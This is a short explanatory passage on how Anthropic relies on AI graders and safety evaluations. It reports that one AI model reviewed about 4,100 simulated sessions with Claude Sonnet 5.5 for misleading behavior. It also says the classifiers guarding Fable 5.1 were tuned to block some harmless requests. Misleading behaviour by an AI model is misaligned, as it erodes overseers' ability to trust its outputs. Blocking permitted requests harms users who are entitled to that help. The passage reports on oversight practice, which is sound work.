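Developers rely on graders for published safety results. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* reports that another AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for misleading behavior. Anthropic has also explained how it adjusts its testing of chat models and safeguards after some updates, but these explanations don't cover its graders. It ran a shorter set of safety evaluations on Claude Opus 4.1 because it considered that model an incremental improvement on Opus 4. For Fable 5.1,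 which was better at hacking than its predecessor, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for the classifiers that block dangerous requests, and accepted that they would also block some harmless ones.
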